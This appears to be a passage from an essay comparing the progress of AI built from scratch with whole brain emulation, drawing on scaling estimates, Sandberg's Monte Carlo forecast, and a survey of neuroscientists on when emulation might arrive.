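In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) repeated his claim that emulation needed no theoretical breakthrough and described three other routes to machine intelligence. Programmers might borrow a few principles from the brain, derive intelligence mathematically, or use enormous computing power to search for programs that worked. He didn't know which route would succeed first.

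The contrast doesn't imply that emulation would come first. AI might have needed only a few more ideas, and people can have an idea much faster than they can build an industry for slicing and imaging brains. Leading AI researchers of the time also thought emulation was unlikely to contribute. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (Katja Grace, 2014) describes a survey in which Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. None of the respondents from the 100 most cited AI authors chose emulation, compared with 46% of respondents at conferences on artificial general intelligence.

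In the discussion Grace hosted, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought emulation itself was somewhat unlikely, because AI developers would use each advance in understanding the brain as it came. Bostrom also expected emulation research to contribute to brain-inspired AI before it produced even a crude emulation.

### How AI made its progress

By late 2026, AI built from scratch had proved major open theorems and often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, while nobody had emulated a worm. The people who bet on AI were right that it would come first, but there are several possible reasons why. If AI developers had discovered a theory of intelligence, the original contrast would stand, since AI would have depended on a new insight. If they had simply bought more computers, AI would have turned out to be the kind of engineering project that emulation was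 supposed to be.

There is still no agreed theory of intelligence. Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next piece of a text, a stage called pretraining. They measure its errors with a number called the loss:

*L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)*,

where *N* is the number of pieces and *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Developers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but not which abilities it will have. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the remark. A good theory of intelligence should have made such predictions possible.

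It is harder to separate better algorithms from more computing power. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on the number of operations *F* used to train it:

*C = k log F + b*.

Here *k* measures how much extra computing helps, and *b* measures the quality of the training method. To estimate *k*, the team used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family the models shared a training recipe and differed in how much computing they used. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

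*e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6*.

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year in total, so better methods would account for slightly more than half of that. This estimate is rough because *k* differed between the Llama families, and across them the yearly gain in efficiency ranged from none to fiftyfold. The share due to better methods could be from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

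Some of his evidence comes from models that were about equally good at predicting text. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. But on Anthropic's version of an index based on Ho and colleagues' method, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. The gains came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. These figures show that how developers used computing power mattered a great deal, but not that the gains required no extra computing power, since reinforcement learning uses it too.

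Better algorithms are not the same as a better theory, because developers can find them by trial. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes AI research in this way. Researchers think of ideas and write code to test them, computers run the tests, and the researchers keep what works. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45*.

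Doubling the computing alone would make progress about 1.37 times as fast, and doubling the labour alone about 1.46 times. Researchers would have to double both to double the rate of progress.

Some ideas also work only on a large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher with a small computer might try such a design and discard it. Ho and colleagues' equation uses one fixed *k* and can't represent gains that grow with scale, so their division between methods and computing is partly artificial.

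AI developers nevertheless needed far less computing than the crudest kind of search would have. Bostrom's lowest estimate for simulating the evolution of intelligence was a computer performing 10³⁰ operations per second for a year, or about 3 × 10³⁷ operations. That is more than 100 billion times the computing used to train most of the 2026 Claude models, although the Claude figure leaves out the experiments before the final training run.

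On Grace's 2014 discussion page, Christiano gave a good explanation for much of the difference. He pointed out that neural networks learn by gradient descent, the method described earlier for fitting brain models, which works out how to adjust every parameter at once, whereas evolution has to try out variations. He thought this alone could save a factor of about ten billion. So AI did depend on a powerful idea, but researchers already had it in 2014.

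### What this does to the original contrast

Sandberg and Bostrom were right that nobody could measure how far AI had to go, but that didn't mean it had far to go. The distance is still largely impossible to measure. Ho and colleagues can estimate how fast capability is rising, but they say it is unclear what a capability score of 3 would mean in practice.

Another point in Bostrom's 2014 article fits what happened better than the contrast between ideas and tools. He wrote that massive hardware could partly substitute for deep mathematical insight. He thought this route was worse than the mathematical one because developers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built. He had described a similar trade-off for emulation, in which better instruments reduce the need for insight. Both projects can therefore advance without a theory of the mind, and AI's success is some evidence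 that this approach can work.

Whole brain emulation has a clearer final goal than AI, but AI developers could check their progress more easily and more often. They could change a training method, run a test and see whether the score improved, and repeat this as often as their computers allowed. Someone who changes a brain model often needs new measurements from living animals to find out whether the change was right.

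### A model of when emulation might arrive

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to put numbers on the other half of the contrast. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, calculates the result and repeats this many times to see how the results vary. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. In each one, emulation of a human arrives when the last of three requirements is ready:

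*T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)*.

| Requirement | What Sandberg varied |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The level of detail needed, centred on electrophysiology (level 5); a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion; and the future price of computing |
| Scanning | A serious start at some point in the next 30 years, followed by about ten years of work, give or take ten |
| Neuroscience | The same starting date, followed by a period of work with a standard deviation of 30 years |

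He assumed that computing would improve quickly and then level off, and fitted curves of this shape to historical data. In his main version, which used data from Koh and Magee, emulation had an even chance of arriving by 2064 if it arrived at all. Half of the successful scenarios fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. He also reported results using an older dataset from the economist William Nordhaus.

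| Result | Koh and Magee data | Nordhaus data |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% |
| Median arrival in the other scenarios | 2064 | 2059 |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |

The last three rows count only scenarios in which emulation arrives. The Nordhaus data produced many more scenarios in which hardware never became good enough, and Sandberg's percentages exclude these. This is mostly why neuroscience seems to replace hardware as the main bottleneck with the Nordhaus data. Neuroscience arrived last in about 28% of all scenarios with the first dataset and 25% with the second.

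Sandberg supplied the neuroscience part of the model himself, so these figures are not evidence about how hard the neuroscience is. He called it the hardest part to estimate, since it depends on funding, luck, and whether researchers choose methods that suit the brain. He could compare scanning with other projects that had scaled up a measurement technique, but nobody will know which past projects are comparable to the neuroscience until researchers understand what kind of problem they face. By then, a forecast will be of little use. The model also assumes that the problem has a solution. Sandberg described the results as largely a combination of his own guesses.

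His caution weakens the claim that people can measure how far away emulation is. They can measure how far scanning and computing have to go, and mapping costs have fallen much as the instruments view would predict. But it is as uncertain how far away the rules for turning a scan into a working model are as it was for AI in 2008. The roadmap had already warned that extra money would help less with those rules.

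One of the model's other inputs, the budget, now looks dated. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about ten times the largest budget Sandberg considered for an emulation. If an emulation project could raise that much, it could get adequate hardware sooner, and hardware would less often be the last requirement met. By the roadmap's estimates, hardware would still be a serious obstacle at level 5.

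### Why the last bottleneck determines the warning

If hardware arrives last, researchers will be able to emulate small animals while a human brain is still too expensive to run, so the public would have plenty of notice. If neuroscience arrives last, the project may stall for years in the way Bostrom described. Sandberg thought a breakthrough could then come suddenly, after society had decided that the field would not succeed. If scanning arrives last, there may be only a few scanned brains at first, and people might make many copies of each.

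The order also affects how many emulations could run at the start. Sandberg calculated that if hardware came last, $1 million would pay for between a thousandth of an emulation and one emulation when the technology arrived. If another requirement came last, computing might by then be cheap enough for the same money to pay for thousands or even billions, although he wasn't sure how seriously to take the extreme cases.

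Grace gave a further reason to expect a jump. Most technologies improve gradually because engineers have to work out each step, but the builders of an emulation would be copying a design that already works. She compared this to finding an advanced civilisation's nanotechnology in a locked box. People might get steadily better at picking locks, but they would have no nanotechnology until they opened the box.

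Christiano replied that partial understanding of the brain would be useful before anyone could copy a whole one. For instance, it could reduce the computing an emulation needed or improve other kinds of AI. He still thought emulation was especially likely to produce a big jump, particularly if imaging and computing became good enough while understanding remained poor.

Researchers are looking for component rules in worms, flies and zebrafish first, so an emulation of one of these animals would probably give some warning of human emulation even if neuroscience were the bottleneck. The warning would be shortest if these rules also worked in mammals with little change.

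### What neuroscientists expect

Sandberg's forecast was one person's, whereas *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on engrams, the physical traces of memory, and 279 had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Only 12% of the first group and 7% of the second replied to the invitation, and about a quarter of those who started did not finish. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer, although the invitation mentioned memory but not emulation.

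Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, but respondents did not agree on which physical details someone would have to measure to recover a memory. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare this with genetics, where biologists know that groups of three DNA bases specify the parts of a protein, while memory researchers have no agreed equivalent.

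For the survey's questions about emulation, respondents imagined that technicians had preserved an animal's brain almost perfectly. If scientists had a detailed map of that brain but had recorded activity only in other members of the species, the median respondent gave a 40% chance that they could in theory build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories. The median rose to 62% if scientists had also recorded from the animal's own brain cells. Many neuroscientists seem to share the view that recordings from a living brain could supply information that a scan leaves out.

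Respondents disagreed more than the medians suggest. On a related question, whether a preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some memories, the median estimate was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Self-described experts on memory storage gave about the same estimates as other respondents.

The survey also asked for the years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated each of three species. These are the median answers:

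| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The respondents' date for human emulation is about 60 years later than Sandberg's. The two aren't quite comparable, because his median leaves out scenarios in which emulation never arrives, while respondents could answer "Never". They also had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125. The dates are informed guesses, and some respondents called their own answers "wild speculation". Nobody asked them whether they expected instruments or theory to cause the delay.

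### Whether AI could speed up the neuroscience

Respondents gave these dates in 2024, before AI could do as much research as it does now. There is evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, because Anthropic had probably also expanded the computing power available for experiments.

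His point matters even more for neuroscience. More researchers, human or artificial, help only if they can test their ideas, and neuroscientists often need living animals for that. If Greenblatt's formula applied to neuroscience, with animal experiments in place of computing, and AI multiplied research labour by ten while the number of experiments stayed the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the right exponents for neuroscience, and they may be less favourable.

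Data analysis is where AI has helped most clearly so far, mainly through the tracing and proofreading software described earlier.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, also expected AI to help with experiments, though less directly. He argued that emulation requires more detailed knowledge of the brain than brain-inspired AI does, but less conceptual understanding. He thought researchers would probably need probes small enough to record events inside synapses in a living brain to get that detail. AI could help design the materials and devices. If he is right, AI would speed up emulation partly by improving the instruments, but researchers would still have to build the probes, implant them in animals and wait for the results.

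AI could also make each experiment more informative. Dalrymple wanted an automated system for the worm that would choose each perturbation based on earlier results, and today's AI might be good enough to run such a system. This might reduce the number of perturbations researchers need, though it couldn't remove biological limits such as the zebrafish's short larval stage.

It is less clear how much AI would help with a shortage of theory. An AI can prove a theorem without a laboratory because a computer can check the proof, but a proposed rule for how a neuromodulator changes a synapse has to be compared with real synapses. Neuroscientists already have many possible explanations of how brains store memories, including changes in synapses, ion channels and the material around cells. AI could add to the list and work out what each predicts, but choosing between them would still take experiments.
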